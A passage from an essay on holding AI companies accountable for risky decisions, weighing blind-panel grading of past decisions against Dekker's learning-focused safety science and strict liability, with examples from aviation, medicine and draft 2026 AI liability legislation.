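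These terms might put some companies off. A voluntary scheme would then attract mainly companies that expect to do well, and its published results would make the industry look better than it is. To reach the others, a regulator would have to make audits compulsory and choose the decisions itself.

### Explaining a decision or grading it

Some safety researchers would object to grading past decisions at all. The aviation safety researcher Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, argues that labels such as "poor decision" are judgements and don't explain why people acted as they did. He thinks people usually do what is reasonable given their knowledge, tools and competing goals, so investigators should find out why an action made sense at the time.

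Dekker's main example is ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed near Miami after oxygen generators caught fire in its hold, killing 110 people. Mechanics working for a contractor had not fitted safety caps to the generators, and prosecutors brought charges. Dekker points out that no caps were available in Miami. The instructions also required the mechanics to distinguish "expired" generators from those that were not "expended", and many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from English documents. Punishing the mechanics would not supply the missing caps or clarify the instructions.

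He also argues that fear of punishment stops people from reporting problems, and that punishing and learning are "mutually exclusive". If he is right, AI company staff who expect a panel to grade them will write down fewer doubts, and future decision files will be less useful.

In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), Dekker warns that a fact can be available without being noticeable to people who are busy with something else. Even a blind panel that spends eight quiet hours with a file may easily find a warning that staff received among hundreds of other messages. A decision that looks like a clear choice in the file may have felt at the time like carrying on as usual. This is a bigger problem for incidents, which staff handle under pressure, than for releases, which someone formally approves.

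Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, similarly warn that investigators who only trace someone's decisions back from the outcome will miss important lessons. Some official bodies ask investigators to take the person's point of view instead. Canada's energy regulator, in its guidance on *Local rationality*, tells investigators to find out how people's actions probably made sense to them at that moment. Roe (2024), in *Local rationality questions*, lists questions for investigators of maternity care in England, such as what was happening around the person, how heavy the workload was and how they would have described the situation to a colleague.

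Grading can support the kind of investigation that Dekker wants, because the blind panel's vote helps show where to look for an explanation. An auditor can put Roe's questions to a company's staff after the panel has voted. If 60% of reviewers would have made the same choice, the evidence or the rules probably led people to it, as Dekker would expect. If only 5% would have, something outside the file probably influenced the decision, such as a launch deadline or a dominant manager, and the interviews should concentrate on finding it.

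Interviews bring knowledge of the outcome back into the review, since the staff know what happened. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) describes how knowing the outcome can produce a lesson that is too simple. In its example, a medical student and a nursing student treat a simulated patient whose blood pressure is falling. The patient improves briefly and then has a cardiac arrest, and afterwards everyone agrees that the students should have called for help sooner. But their treatment might have worked, and calling for help would have left only one of them with the patient.

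According to Motavalli and Nestel, the only method that has consistently reduced hindsight bias is to give at most two or three explanations of how the same events could have ended differently. They also suggest stopping some exercises before the patient gets worse, which works much like a cut-off.

Dekker's claim that an organisation can't both punish and learn is probably too strong. *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) took up the same dispute in medicine, where some people thought the focus on faulty systems had gone too far. Wachter wrote in *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009) that finding the right balance between "no blame" and individual accountability would save lives. An AI company could similarly protect staff who make honest misjudgements but discipline anyone who hides a test result. The panel's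 vote alone can't justify discipline, because it measures the quality of the decision, not anyone's honesty.

### Accountability by results

Strict liability takes the opposite approach to Dekker's. It makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if the company took every reasonable precaution, so no panel, blinded or not, has to decide whether the company should pay.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts adopted strict liability for defective products partly because injured people found it hard to prove that manufacturers had been negligent. The courts later moved back towards considering fault in cases about design or warnings. The paper describes truly strict liability as a workable option for AI, but says private insurance would be more efficient for unexpected losses.

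Strict liability also deals with bad industry norms better than a blind panel can. Suppose an attack would cause $100 million in damage, and a $2 million safeguard would cut its probability from 5% to 2%, reducing the expected damage by $3 million. A company that must pay for any damage would save money by buying the safeguard, but one that pays only when it falls below industry practice can skip it if its competitors do.

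Baron and Hershey, who studied outcome bias, still see a case for punishing people more when the consequences are worse. It is often hard to find out what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Applying this as a general rule may also set a clearer example for others, even when a court knows what the person knew.

A blind panel can conclude little when records are missing, but a company should not escape responsibility by failing to keep them. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability serves victims better when evidence about how people and an AI system interacted is genuinely unavailable, and that missing evidence isn't neutral if the company controlled the logs.

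However, strict liability works poorly if nobody can trace the harm to the company, or if the damage is more than the company can pay. It also makes a company pay for visible harm without crediting it for the harm it prevents. In Lehner and Yeo's hospital example, AI raises the value of the results from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But penalties for mistakes that people notice and blame on the AI reduce the hospital's own expected value to 0.15, so the hospital would do better to reject a tool that helps its patients.

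Under strict liability, the company in the first example would pay for eight harmful decisions but not for the 16 unsound ones that ended well. Over thousands of small decisions, the payments would still give it a strong reason to improve. But for a rare catastrophe, the first payment would come too late, so somebody has to examine risky decisions before one goes wrong.

Lawmakers are considering both approaches. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, which normally means taking reasonable precautions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out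 AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The withdrawal of Europe's proposed AI Liability Directive has led to calls for a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes that the debate now includes harm that AI agents cause during testing. To cover such cases, an audit would need to review decisions to start tests as well as release decisions.

A blind panel's verdict would be useful evidence under a duty of care, because the court would have to decide whether the decision was reasonable when it was made, before anyone knew the outcome. Under strict liability, the verdict would not affect whether the company pays. The company would still need it to work out whether the harm came from a bad decision, which it can correct, or from a risk it had knowingly and reasonably accepted.
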